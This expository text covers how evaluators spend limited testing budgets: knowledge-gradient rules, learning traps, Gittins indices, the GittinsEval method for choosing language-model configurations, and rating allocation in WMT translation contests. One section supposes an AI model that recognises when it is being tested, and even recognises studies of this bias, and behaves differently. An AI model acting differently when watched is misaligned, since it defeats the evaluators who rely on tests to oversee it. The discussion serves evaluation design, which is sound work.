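The rule assumes the budget is large enough for the blocks it considers. With five tests left, the rule would still score the option in the table on a block of 17 tests, and the evaluator might use all five on it without getting past the flat part of the curve. Powell and Ryzhov suggest scoring every option on a block of the same fixed length instead, and using simulations to find the best length for the budget. A simpler safeguard is to consider only blocks no longer than the number of tests left.

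### Runs that stop too early

Repeating a weak test makes up for its weakness only if its errors average out. If a test of an AI agent stops too soon, its errors are all in the same direction, so repeating the test does not remove them.

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) an agent may use on a task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested what happens when the limit rises. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. The agents could submit as many answers as they liked, and in half of the attempts they learned whether each answer was correct. The table compares the usual limits with the extended ones:

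| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

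The size of the understatement depends heavily on the benchmark. The software benchmarks gained little because their usual limits are already high. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks and varied widely between models. The scoring also favours long runs, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when agents learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they did not.

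The effect is clearer in cybersecurity, where a low score could wrongly reassure an evaluator. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of its tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With a limit of 50 million, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours.

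A single long task can produce an S-curve within one run. The Last Ones is a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A run limited to 10 million tokens is therefore useless to an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can complete the attack, and so is a second run with the same limit.

Repeating a test averages out noise but does not correct bias. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. A thousand runs at the lower limit would give a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 6%, far below the rate the model might reach with more tokens. KG(\*) would not detect the error, because its formula assumes that a long enough block of runs converges on the true value.

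Several short attempts can sometimes replace a long one. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading tokens over parallel attempts helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where the agent only has to answer a question. It helped least on tasks where the agent must build on its own earlier work.

AISI's cyber runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so they become expensive only when multiplied across many tasks and repeats. An evaluator could instead run only a few tasks at both the low and high limits, estimate the gap, and use it to correct the low-limit scores on the other tasks. But McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large token budgets, so a correction estimated on last year's models may be too small for this year's.

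### Researchers who never study the bias

Correcting a biased test requires measuring its bias, but that measurement can have a one-step value of zero. Liang and Mu (2020), in *Complementary Information and Learning Traps*, show how a research community can neglect such work. Their motivating case is measuring dopamine in patients with Parkinson's disease. A sensor may also respond to other brain chemicals, so its readings are more useful to researchers who know how much those chemicals distort them.

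In their simplest example, researchers want to know a quantity ω, and an unknown bias b affects one of the instruments. Each researcher in turn runs one test and publishes the result. Three tests are available, each with independent noise of variance 1:

- X₁ = 3ω + b + noise, a sensitive but biased instrument
- X₂ = b + noise, a study of the bias alone
- X₃ = ω + noise, an unbiased but less sensitive instrument.

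Each researcher picks the test that most reduces the uncertainty about ω immediately, which is the test that adds the most precision (the inverse of variance). X₃ adds a precision of 1. Dividing X₁ by 3 gives ω plus an error with variance (v + 1)/9, where v is the current variance of b, so X₁ adds 9/(v + 1). X₂ adds nothing, because b by itself contains no information about ω. The researchers therefore pick X₃ when v is above 8.

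The result of X₃ contains no information about b, so every later researcher faces the same comparison and also chooses X₃. But subtracting X₂ from X₁ leaves 3ω plus noise of variance 2, which adds a precision of 9/2 for two tests, or 2.25 per test. The researchers would therefore learn 2.25 times as fast by alternating X₁ and X₂. Liang and Mu call the repeated use of X₃ a learning trap, and show that with other numbers the loss of speed can be arbitrarily large.

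KG(\*) has the same problem because it considers only repetitions of the same test. Repeating X₂ reveals nothing about ω, and with v = 16, even unlimited repetitions of X₁ add a precision of only 9/16.

Whether a trap can exist depends on which groups of tests can reveal ω. Liang and Mu define a complementary set as a group of tests that would reveal ω if repeated forever, but not if any one of them were missing. Suppose there are K unknowns, including ω and all the biases. If every complementary set contains K tests, nobody can learn ω without also learning every bias, and short-sighted researchers eventually settle on the fastest combination, whatever their starting beliefs. If a slower complementary set contains fewer than K tests, some starting beliefs generally lead these researchers to use that set forever. In the example, K is 2 and X₃ is a complementary set by itself.

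Oddly, this means a worse instrument can help. If X₃ had the same bias as X₁ and measured ω + b, researchers could no longer avoid the bias and would end up alternating X₁ and X₂.

The remedies follow from the same reasoning:

- More precise instruments do not generally help. If every test in the example becomes ten times as precise, the bias variance above which researchers choose X₃ falls from 8 to 0.8, so the trap catches more of them.
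- Larger projects do help, if each researcher can divide several tests among different instruments. In the example two tests are enough, because X₁ and X₂ together add a precision of at least 4.5, compared with 2 for a pair of X₃ tests.
- A funder can pay for research on the bias and publish it. A single X₂ test lowers the variance of b to below 1, whatever it was before, and from then on even short-sighted researchers choose between X₁ and X₂.

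An AI evaluation has this structure if the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Let ω be the model's tendency to behave harmfully in ordinary use, and let b be the unknown amount by which its behaviour in tests departs from its ordinary behaviour. X₁ is a large automated evaluation. X₂ is a study of b, such as a comparison of matched tasks with and without signs of a test. X₃ might be a human review of a small sample of real conversations.

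With the example's numbers and a variance of 16 for b, the automated evaluation adds about half as much precision as the human review. After one study of the bias, it adds more than four times as much. But an evaluator with one week left before a release would still choose the review, because the study alone gives no information about ω. The same reasoning applies to the gap between short and long agent runs.

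Liang and Mu prove their result for a simple model in which everyone knows how strongly each test responds to ω and b. An evaluator may not know this, and an AI that recognises ordinary tests may also recognise a study of the bias. Their main model also holds ω and b fixed, so trapped researchers still learn the truth, but more slowly. In an extension where these unknowns drift over time, the loss from a trap is permanent and can be arbitrarily large. AI evaluation is closer to the extension, because both the tendency and the bias can change with every new AI model.

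### When one-step choice is safe

Picking the best next test is safe when the expected gain from a given test never increases as other results come in. Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause call this strong form of diminishing returns adaptive submodularity, and *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (Wang and Powell, 2016) applies it to the choice among noisy options. If the property holds and no test has a negative expected gain, always picking the best next test achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible policy's value for the same number of tests.

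The guarantee follows from diminishing returns. Suppose the best policy uses N tests. At any point, also running those N tests would close the whole remaining gap to the best policy's value. Because returns diminish, at least one available test must be expected to close 1/N of the gap, and the one-step policy picks a test at least that good. After N steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/N)ᴺ of the original, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%.

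A search for different kinds of failure can satisfy the condition. If each kind counts once and the tests succeed or fail independently, every discovery leaves fewer new kinds for the remaining tests to find.

The 60% test violates this condition. Its one-step value is 0 at the start but 1.7 after a clear result, because the evaluator is then exactly undecided. A one-step policy achieves 0% of the possible value here, so no fixed percentage could be guaranteed. Liang and Mu's tests also violate the condition, because studying the bias makes the biased instrument more valuable.

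Wang and Powell prove that the property also fails whenever an evaluator chooses among unrelated options with normally distributed beliefs and noisy tests. Suppose option A leads option B by 3, and a test of B would typically move B's estimate by 1. That test is worth about 0.0004. If a bad result for A cuts the lead to 1, the same test of B is worth 0.08, about 200 times as much. Without the property, the 63% guarantee no longer holds, but the knowledge gradient may still be a good policy. Wang and Powell recommend running simulations to find out which policy suits a given problem.

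An evaluator can check for misleading one-step scores by calculating the value of every pair of tests, including the same test twice. Ten kinds of test make 55 pairs. If a pair is worth more than the separate values of its two tests added together, that is a sign that the one-step scores are misleading. This check would expose both the 60% test and the learning trap, but it can miss weaker tests. If the test in the release example were right only 55% of the time, two clear results would leave the probability of danger just above 1/7, so the pair would also be worth nothing. Only a series of three or more would have any value.

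## Picking a language-model configuration with Gittins indices

An index policy, which scores each option separately, is the best possible policy for one class of problems. An option's score, called its index, is the sure payment that would be as attractive as the uncertain option. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, present this comparison as a design principle that is often useful even where it is not exactly optimal. One recent use is choosing a language-model configuration, which is a combination of model, prompt and settings.

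### Weitzman's boxes

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes the simplest case. A searcher faces several closed boxes and knows the probabilities of the prizes in each. Opening a box costs a fee and reveals its prize. The searcher can stop at any time and keeps only the best prize found. For an evaluator, a box might be a configuration, with the cost of a full evaluation as its fee and the resulting score as its prize.

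Suppose the searcher already holds a sure prize r. Opening a box with fee c and unknown prize X helps only if X is larger than r, and the gain is then the excess. The fee equals the average gain when

c = E[max(X − r, 0)].

The r that solves this equation is the box's index, which Weitzman calls its reservation price. His rule is to open the closed box with the highest index, and to stop once the best prize found exceeds the index of every closed box.

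Box A costs 10 to open and pays 100 with probability 0.5, otherwise nothing. Its index r solves 10 = 0.5 × (100 − r), so r = 80. Box B costs 5 and pays 60 with probability 0.9, which gives an index of 54.4. A myopic policy would open B first because its expected net payoff is higher (49 against 40), but Weitzman's rule opens A first because its index is higher.

Both orders yield the same prize, which is 100 if A contains it and otherwise whatever is in B. The prize averages 77 either way, so only the fees differ. A searcher who starts with A stops on finding 100, and so pays for B only half the time and spends an average of 12.5. A searcher who starts with B always opens A too, because even a prize of 60 is below A's index, and so pays 15. After fees, starting with A is therefore worth an average of 64.5 and starting with B is worth 62. The loss from the myopic order is small here, but Scully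 and Terenin note that it can be arbitrarily large in other cases.

Only prizes above r enter the equation, so a box's worse outcomes don't affect its index. If A yielded 50 instead of nothing when it failed, its index would still be 80. Weitzman explains that the only reason to open a box now rather than later is the chance that it will end the search. In his example, a research department can develop a technology that saves 100 or 55 with equal probability, or a riskier one that saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The riskier project costs more, takes twice as long and is worth only 19.7 by itself, against 55.5 for the other. Developing it first is still slightly better, at 56.3 against 55.9 for starting with the other.

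For a box that pays R with probability p and otherwise nothing, the index is R − c/p. If all the boxes offer the same R, the searcher should start with the box that has the highest probability of success per dollar. The same rule applies to an evaluator who needs only one confirmed danger to block a release. Suppose a $50,000 study has a 20% chance of confirming a danger, and a $5,000 study of an unrelated danger has a 5% chance. Starting with the cheaper study costs $52,500 on average, while starting with the more expensive one costs $54,000.

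*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) credits Kleinberg and colleagues with a new way of understanding Weitzman's rule, almost forty years after he published it. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2019) explains the argument using an investor who pays the fee for each box the searcher opens and in return receives any part of the chosen prize above that box's index. The investor can't profit on average, and breaks even if the searcher always keeps a prize that exceeds its box's index. The searcher now opens boxes for free, but each prize is capped at its box's index. No policy can have a higher expected value than that of the largest capped prize, and Weitzman's rule achieves this value. In the example, A's capped prize is 80 or nothing and B's is 54.4 or nothing, so the expected value is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 54.4 = 64.5.

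### Gittins's theorem

In the bandit problem that Gittins solved, every pull of an arm earns a reward, and each reward counts for β times as much as the one before, where β is a number between 0 and 1. The sure alternative is a fixed payment per pull. An arm's index is the payment that leaves the decision-maker indifferent between taking it forever and trying the arm first, with the right to switch to the payment later. Equivalently, the index is the highest achievable value of

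(expected discounted reward before stopping) / (expected discounted number of pulls before stopping),

over all rules for when to stop pulling that arm. The theorem states that always pulling the arm with the highest index maximises the expected discounted reward.

Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* tabulates the index for drugs that either work or fail, with β = 0.9. If a doctor's beliefs are equivalent to 2 successes in 5 patients for one drug and 6 in 13 for another, the indices are 0.5163 and 0.5156. The doctor should try the drug with the shorter record next, although its expected success rate is lower. An extra failure always lowers the index, so a treatment with one success in 10 patients ranks above a treatment with one in 11, a comparison that the online knowledge gradient got wrong.

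In Weber's proof, a gambler pays a charge for every pull of an arm. The arm's index equals its fair charge, which is the most the gambler would pay per pull with the right to stop at any time. If poor results push the index below the current charge, the casino lowers the charge to the new index to keep the gambler playing. The charge stays the same after good results. No gambler can profit on average on these terms, so the expected reward of any policy is at most the expected total of the charges paid under it.

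The charges on an arm never rise, and they depend only on that arm's own results. Suppose one arm's successive charges are 5, 3 and 1, and another's are 4 and 2. Earlier payments count more, so the largest discounted total comes from paying the charges in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Always pulling the arm with the highest index produces this order. The gambler also breaks even, because they never leave an arm whose index is above its charge. The policy's expected reward therefore equals the highest total of charges possible under any policy.

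Scully and Terenin prove a general version that covers both the boxes and the bandit. It also covers options that reveal their value in stages, such as a box with a label that costs something to read. The theorem has four conditions:

- The arms are independent, so a result from one reveals nothing about another.
- The evaluator tests one arm at a time.
- An arm stays frozen while the evaluator tests others.
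- Either future rewards shrink at a constant rate, or each test has a cost and the evaluator makes a single choice at the end.

### When the conditions fail

Small changes to the two-box problem show why these conditions matter. Each box's index comes from that box alone, so A keeps its index of 80 and B its index of 54.4 throughout:

| Change to the problem | Value of opening A first | Value of a better plan |
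|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | – |
| There is time to open only one box | 40 | 49 (open B) |
| Changing boxes costs 8, and the equipment is set up for B | 52.5 | 54 (B first) |
| B's prize falls to 40 while the searcher opens A | 55.5 | 62 (B first) |
| A scan costing 1 shows whether A is empty | 64.5 | 68.5 (scan first) |

The advantage of a risky first choice is that the searcher can fall back on another box afterwards, and a fixed budget removes that advantage. An evaluator with a week left before a release may be in this position. Switching costs arise when each new kind of test needs its own software environment or laboratory. The best choice then depends on what the evaluator has already set up, which an index computed from one arm alone can't include.

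Drift matters if a company updates a hosted model between tests. Peter Whittle extended the index to arms that change while nobody tests them, but with weaker guarantees.

The scan is an example of correlation. Treated as a box, it contains no prize, so its index is −1 and Weitzman's rule never opens it. The same limitation kept researchers from studying a biased instrument in the previous section. The index can still be useful when options are correlated. Bayesian optimisation searches by using a statistical model to predict the scores of untested options from those of similar ones, and an evaluator can recompute every index after each result. Scully and Terenin say that such an index takes account of past correlations but disregards future ones. In the experiments they describe, it matched or beat most of the alternatives.

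Testing several arms at once also changes the problem, because a searcher who must order both boxes together always pays both fees. That plan is worth 62, which may still be better than waiting for the first result if delay does serious harm.

### How GittinsEval works

*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) applies the theorem to language models. Its method, GittinsEval, treats each configuration as an arm and a batch of benchmark questions as one pull. Each batch gives only partial information about a configuration's score, so the index has to account for all the batches that might follow.

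The belief about each configuration's score is a normal distribution. In the general version of the method, it starts with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The method gives a batch of B answers a noise variance of 1/(4B), the largest possible for answers that are either right or wrong. If a configuration gets 7 of its first 8 questions right, its estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.71 and its standard deviation falls to 0.13. By the knowledge gradient's formula for σ̃, the first batch of eight typically moves the estimate by 0.15 and the second by 0.08. Because the noise variance is fixed, the evaluator knows these sizes before testing begins.

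To find the index, the method compares one configuration with a sure score α. Let s be the current estimate, s′ the estimate after the next batch, c the cost of a batch and H the number of batches in the whole benchmark. The value of the best decision after n batches is

V_H(s) = max(s, α)

Vₙ(s) = max { α, −c + E[Vₙ₊₁(s′)] } for n < H.

The index is the smallest α at which it is best to take the sure score immediately. Computing it uses the same kind of recursion as in the opening section, but for only one configuration, so a computer can solve it quickly.

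A further simplification comes from the normal distribution. Raising both s and α by 0.1 raises every value by 0.1 and leaves the decision the same, so only the gap between s and α matters. The index is therefore

Gₙ(s) = s − rₙ,

where the root rₙ is the gap at which continuing and stopping are equally good. The computer works out all the roots beforehand, and during the evaluation it only looks one up and subtracts it. Suppose one batch is left, costs 0.0008 and would typically move the estimate by 0.04. The root is then about −0.067, so a configuration with an estimate of 0.70 has an index of 0.767. It is worth finishing unless a rival is certain to score at least that much.

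The costs must be in the same units as the scores. In the main experiments with equal costs, each answer has a cost of 0.0001, so testing one configuration on 1,000 questions is equivalent to losing 10 percentage points of accuracy. In other experiments, the cost depends on the model's price. On one benchmark, the most expensive model cost almost 700 times as much per question as the cheapest, a difference that a rule counting only questions would ignore.

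After each batch, the method updates the estimate and tests the unfinished configuration with the highest index. Once a configuration has answered every question, its index equals its actual score. The method stops when a finished configuration has the highest index, because no unfinished one is then worth testing further.

An evaluator may have to choose before that point. GittinsEval therefore has a more cautious rule for recommendations, which doesn't affect what the evaluator tests next. The rule subtracts one standard deviation from each estimate and recommends the configuration with the highest result. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a configuration with 7 right answers out of 8 has an estimate of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so it scores 0.58. One with 139 right out of 200 has an estimate of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.03, so it scores 0.66 and gets the recommendation.

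In one run that Xie and colleagues describe, the cautious rule reduced the number of changes in the recommendation from 139 to 38 and average regret from 0.048 to 0.029. With a prior fitted to the benchmark, changes fell from 49 to 37, but regret stayed about the same. If the statistical model is right, recommending the highest estimate minimises expected regret, so caution can only increase it. The cautious rule makes recommendations more stable and gives some protection against a poor prior.

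### The replays

Xie and colleagues tested GittinsEval by replay on four benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), AlpacaEval (instruction following), and MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects). For MMLU, they combined 15 models with 100 prompt templates and treated each subject as a separate problem.

| Benchmark | Configurations | Questions | One full evaluation, as a share of all |
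|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 122 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| PIQA | 103 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| AlpacaEval | 152 | 805 | 0.7% |
| MMLU (each subject) | 1,500 | 100 to 1,534 | 0.07% |

GittinsEval often reached near-zero simple regret with 1–2% of the answers needed to test every configuration on every question. On GSM8K, 1% is 1,220 answers, little more than a full evaluation of one configuration requires. The stopping rule typically ended the evaluation at 1–10% of the full number of answers, usually after regret had levelled off.

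On GSM8K, PIQA and AlpacaEval, GittinsEval reached low regret at much lower cost than two Bayesian optimisation methods, PBGI and BOHB. PBGI uses Weitzman's index and evaluates each configuration it selects on the whole benchmark. BOHB first tests configurations on small samples of questions, then tests those that do well on larger samples. On MMLU, however, PBGI and BOHB sometimes had lower regret than GittinsEval, particularly in subjects with few questions.

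One likely reason is the number of configurations the budget could fully evaluate. With equal costs, the 10% budget let PBGI evaluate 12 configurations on GSM8K, six of them chosen at random, but 150 in each MMLU subject. Both methods also use results from similar configurations, and MMLU has many of these because each model appears with 100 prompts. GittinsEval's standard version treats all 1,500 configurations as unrelated.

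Adding correlations to GittinsEval gave mixed results. It helped most on MMLU subjects with few questions, but regret fell more slowly than without correlations on PIQA and, with equal costs, on GSM8K and AlpacaEval. Xie and colleagues still computed each configuration's index as if only that configuration would be tested further, so the index did not include the value of what a test would reveal about other configurations.

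The reported savings are probably somewhat optimistic for a new benchmark. The stronger version of GittinsEval uses a prior based on average scores from the same data the replay tests it on. An evaluator with a new benchmark would need to base the prior on related tasks. Xie and colleagues also chose the batch sizes and the cost of 0.0001 per answer after trying alternatives on these benchmarks. With a cost ten times higher, the evaluation stopped earlier, but early regret was often higher. With a cost ten times lower, it did not stop within the 10% budget on some MMLU subjects.

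The index itself may also explain only part of GittinsEval's performance. Thompson sampling, a simpler rule, draws a random score from each configuration's posterior and tests the configuration with the highest draw. With equal costs, one version did about as well as GittinsEval on GSM8K and PIQA. When both methods used general priors and based their recommendations on the posterior, Thompson sampling could do better on easy MMLU subjects. GittinsEval still had an advantage in other settings, such as GSM8K with unequal costs.

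### What the theorem covers

The optimality theorem applies to a narrower problem than the one in the replays. It covers both the order of testing and the stopping rule, but only if the configurations are independent, the normal model is correct and the evaluator may recommend only a configuration that has answered every question. It does not cover recommendations that GittinsEval makes before a configuration has answered every question.

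The problem becomes much harder if the searcher can choose an option before finishing its evaluation, even with Weitzman's boxes. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, showed that both the best order and the best stopping rule can change if the searcher may take a box unopened. Suppose the searcher has box A and a new box C, which pays 95 or 60 with equal probability and costs 7 to open. C has an index of 81, so Weitzman's rule opens it before A, for an expected value of 75.5 after fees. Opening A first and, if it is empty, taking C unopened avoids C's fee and raises the expected value to 78.75.

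Fu, Li and Liu (2022) proved in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* that finding the best policy for this version is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. They also gave an efficient method that comes as close to the best value as the searcher likes. Beyhaghi and Cai (2022) showed in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* that there is a best policy that follows at most two preset orders and switches between them at most once. These results apply to boxes that reveal everything at once, whereas GittinsEval's configurations reveal their scores in batches. The evidence for GittinsEval's early recommendations is therefore the replays and the separate bounds that Xie and colleagues prove under the normal model.

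### From the best configuration to a safe one

GittinsEval suits a laboratory that wants to pick the safest of several system prompts or filters, if it has a benchmark that scores safety. But simple regret compares the chosen configuration only with the other candidates, so it can be zero even if all of them fail the laboratory's safety standard for release.

A good record during the search is also weaker evidence than the same record from a configuration chosen in advance. If a configuration chosen in advance gives 200 safe answers in a row, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1.5%. Suppose instead that the evaluator tests 100 configurations on 200 questions each, and all of them have a true failure rate of 2%. If their errors are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one gives no unsafe answers, and the evaluator would be likely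 to pick it. The laboratory should therefore test the chosen configuration again on new questions. Showing with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.3% takes about 1,000 safe answers in a row, however quick the search was.

The index is even less suitable for dividing a budget among several hazards of one model. It does not account for an option's worse outcomes because it assumes the searcher can reject an option that turns out badly. That assumption fails here because a laboratory that releases a model releases all of its hazards with it.

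## Ranking translation systems with few human ratings: ranking and selection

GittinsEval needs a price for each answer, which determines how long the evaluation runs. Contest organisers usually have money for a fixed number of ratings instead. A large example is the general translation task of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual contest in which people rate the output of competing systems. The 2025 contest covered 60 systems and 30 language pairs, but people evaluated translations for only half of the pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

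Human ratings are expensive and noisy. In *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.57 points, far more than the usual difference between two leading systems.

Ranking and selection methods find the best of several options despite such noise. They can also find the worst, such as the most dangerous of several AI models, if the evaluator reverses the scores.

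### A guaranteed answer or a fixed budget

Frazier traces ranking and selection to a 1954 paper by Robert Bechhofer. In Bechhofer's method, the evaluator first chooses the smallest difference worth detecting, called the indifference zone, and a minimum probability of picking the best option. The evaluator then calculates how many tests each option needs to reach that probability whenever the best option leads by at least that difference.

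Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the evaluator wants to be 95% sure of picking the better of two systems if they differ by 2 points. Each system then needs

n = 2 × (1.645 × 20 / 2)² ≈ 540 ratings.

Halving the difference to 1 point quadruples the number of ratings needed. With 15 systems, the best one has to score above 14 others, and dividing the 5% risk equally among those comparisons raises the requirement to about 1,450 ratings per system, or nearly 22,000 in total.

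Some of that noise disappears if every system translates the same texts. Suppose the 20-point standard deviation combines disagreement between raters (a standard deviation of 16) and differences in difficulty between texts (12). On shared texts, the differences in difficulty cancel out, and the two systems need only about 350 ratings each.

These fixed-confidence methods guarantee a level of accuracy but let the number of samples vary. Fixed-budget methods set the number of samples and try to minimize the probability of a wrong choice, without guaranteeing any particular level. Machine-learning researchers study both under the name best-arm identification. Unlike the knowledge gradient, most of these methods treat choosing a slightly worse system as just as bad as choosing a much worse one.

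### Optimal computing budget allocation

The best-known fixed-budget rule is optimal computing budget allocation, which Chen, Lin, Yücesan and Chick published in 2000. It is easiest to derive by pretending that the evaluator already knows the true values. Let b be the best option and let option i trail it by δᵢ. One test of i has noise with standard deviation σᵢ, and i receives Nᵢ tests. The measured difference between b and i then has the standard deviation

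sᵢ = √(σᵢ²/Nᵢ + σ_b²/N_b),

and i wrongly finishes ahead with probability Φ(−δᵢ/sᵢ). Adding up these probabilities for all the rivals gives an upper limit on the chance of a wrong choice. The rule looks for the division of the budget that makes this sum as small as possible.

At the best division, one more test must be worth the same wherever the evaluator spends it. Let gᵢ be the amount by which rival i's error probability falls per unit reduction in sᵢ². One more test of i reduces sᵢ² by about σᵢ²/Nᵢ², so it is worth gᵢσᵢ²/Nᵢ². One more test of b reduces every sᵢ² by about σ_b²/N_b², so it is worth that amount times the sum of all the gᵢ. Setting these values equal and eliminating the gᵢ leaves

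N_b = σ_b √(Σ Nᵢ²/σᵢ²).

To divide the remaining tests among the rivals, note that with a large budget each error probability shrinks roughly like exp(−δᵢ²/2sᵢ²). The rival with the smallest ratio δᵢ/sᵢ soon accounts for almost all of the risk, so the best division makes the ratios equal. If b has many more tests than any rival, sᵢ² is close to σᵢ²/Nᵢ, and equal ratios require

Nᵢ ∝ (σᵢ/δᵢ)².

A rival at half the distance needs four times as many tests, and so does a rival with twice the noise.

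If three options have equal noise and two of them trail the best by 1 and 2, those two rivals receive tests in the ratio 4 : 1, and the best receives √(4² + 1²) ≈ 4.1 on the same scale. Out of 1,000 tests, the best option gets 452, the close rival 438 and the distant one 110.

The rule's benefit depends on the budget. If each test has a noise of 10, the summed error probability with 4,000 tests is 0.5% under uniform allocation and 0.15% under the rule. With 1,000 tests, it is about 10% under both, because the rule lowers the close rival's chance of finishing ahead from 9.8% to 6.8% but raises the distant rival's from 0.5% to 3.0%.

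The approximation is also poor in this example, because the best option receives barely more tests than its close rival. Glynn and Juneja avoided the approximation in 2004 by using large-deviations theory, which describes how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink. They kept the full expression for sᵢ and equalised δᵢ/sᵢ exactly, which changes the ratio from 4.1 : 4 : 1 to about 7 : 7 : 1. To reach the same very low error rate, the simpler rule needs about 5% more tests than theirs, and uniform allocation needs 40% more. But their allocation is optimal only in the limit, as the number of tests grows towards infinity. With 4,000 tests, its summed error probability is 0.22%, slightly worse than the simpler rule's.

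### When the gaps are unknown

The rule requires the gaps, which the evaluator can find only by testing. Sequential versions therefore start by testing every option a few times; Frazier gives ten as a common number. The evaluator then estimates the gaps and noise levels, calculates the division for a slightly larger budget, runs the extra tests and calculates again.

Unlucky early results can leave the best option undertested for a long time. Suppose the best option leads by 1 point in truth but appears to be 8 points behind after its first ten tests, while another option appears to be 1 point behind. The formula then gives the best option one sixty-fourth as many tests as the other. If the noise in each test has a standard deviation of 10 points, an error this large has about a 2% chance of occurring in any one pair, and a contest has many pairs. A larger first batch helps, as does a minimum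 share of tests for every option.

Daniel Russo's top-two sampling, from 2016, uses the whole posterior instead of estimated gaps. It modifies Thompson sampling, which draws a random score for each option from the posterior and tests the option with the highest score. Once a leader emerges, ordinary Thompson sampling gives it nearly all the tests, so the evaluator learns little about the rivals. In top-two sampling, the evaluator tests the highest-scoring option only half of the time. The other half, the evaluator redraws until a different option comes first and tests that one. An option with a poor but uncertain record still gets a high score occasionally, which gives it a chance to recover. In the three-option example, using half of the tests on the leader is close to the 47% given by Glynn and Juneja's condition.

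### Two rules for a translation contest

Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, adapted these ideas to WMT. They wanted to put the leading systems in the right order as well as find the winner, so they scored each ranking by a weighted version of Kendall's rank correlation. The score is the total weight of the pairs of systems ranked in the same order as in the full data, minus the total weight of the pairs ranked in the opposite order, divided by the weight of all pairs. The system at rank r has a weight of 1/r², and a pair's weight is the product of its two systems' weights. With 15 systems, the top pair carries 35% of the total weight and the bottom pair 0.003%. Swapping only the top two systems lowers the score from 1 to 0.29.

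Both of their rules begin with five ratings for every system. The first rule then picks the next system to rate at random, with probability proportional to 1/rank in the current ranking. In a contest with 15 systems, the leader gets 30% of these ratings and the last system 2%.

The choice of 1/rank comes from a calculation. If system m has weight ωₘ and nₘ ratings with noise variance σ², the weighted uncertainty of all the scores is Σ ωₘσ²/nₘ. One more rating of m lowers this by about ωₘσ²/nₘ². These gains are equal when nₘ is proportional to √ωₘ, which is 1/rank for the weights above. The theorem Zouhar and colleagues prove is therefore about the uncertainty of the scores, used as a proxy for ranking errors, and it assumes equal noise. It also ignores the gaps between scores, so the three options in the earlier example would receive tests in the ratio 6:3:2 even if the leader were far ahead.

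Their second rule, confusion minimisation, does use the gaps. For systems a and b, it estimates the probability that their current order is right as

P = Φ( |gap| / √(σₐ²/nₐ + σ_b²/n_b) ).

It then calculates how much P would rise if system a had one more rating and the same average. The next rating goes to the system with the largest weighted sum of these rises over all its rivals. A system that is clearly in the lead therefore stops receiving ratings.

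The formula undervalues testing very close pairs because it holds the averages fixed, while in practice new ratings move them. For two systems that are exactly tied, the formula keeps P at 50% however many ratings they receive. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 and each system has 50 ratings, the formula gives a pair 4 points apart nearly 19 times the gain of a pair 12 points apart, which is sensible, but also six times the gain of a pair only 0.4 points apart.

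Neither rule finds the best possible allocation. Zouhar and colleagues proved that finding it is NP-hard even when every rating is known in advance. Their proof constructs groups of systems in which one system's average overtakes the others only after an exact number of ratings. Choosing which groups to complete on a limited budget is then the knapsack problem, a standard hard problem about packing the most valuable items under a weight limit. The theorem covers only the worst case and doesn't establish how well simple rules do on ordinary ratings.

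### Replays of 37 contests

To find out, they replayed 37 WMT campaigns from 2023 to 2025, each covering one language pair in one year. The campaigns had 15 systems and 570 items on average, and about 290,000 human ratings altogether. The table gives the average agreement with the full ranking across a range of budgets, for three different goals:

| Rule | Order at the top | Whole order, equal weights | Order at the bottom |
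|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform allocation | 0.924 | 0.892 | 0.920 |
| Proportional to 1/rank | 0.951 | 0.885 | 0.897 |
| Confusion minimisation | 0.950 | 0.881 | 0.883 |
| Successive rejects | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.879 |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.943 | 0.898 | 0.915 |
| 1/rank, counted from the bottom | 0.874 | 0.872 | 0.922 |

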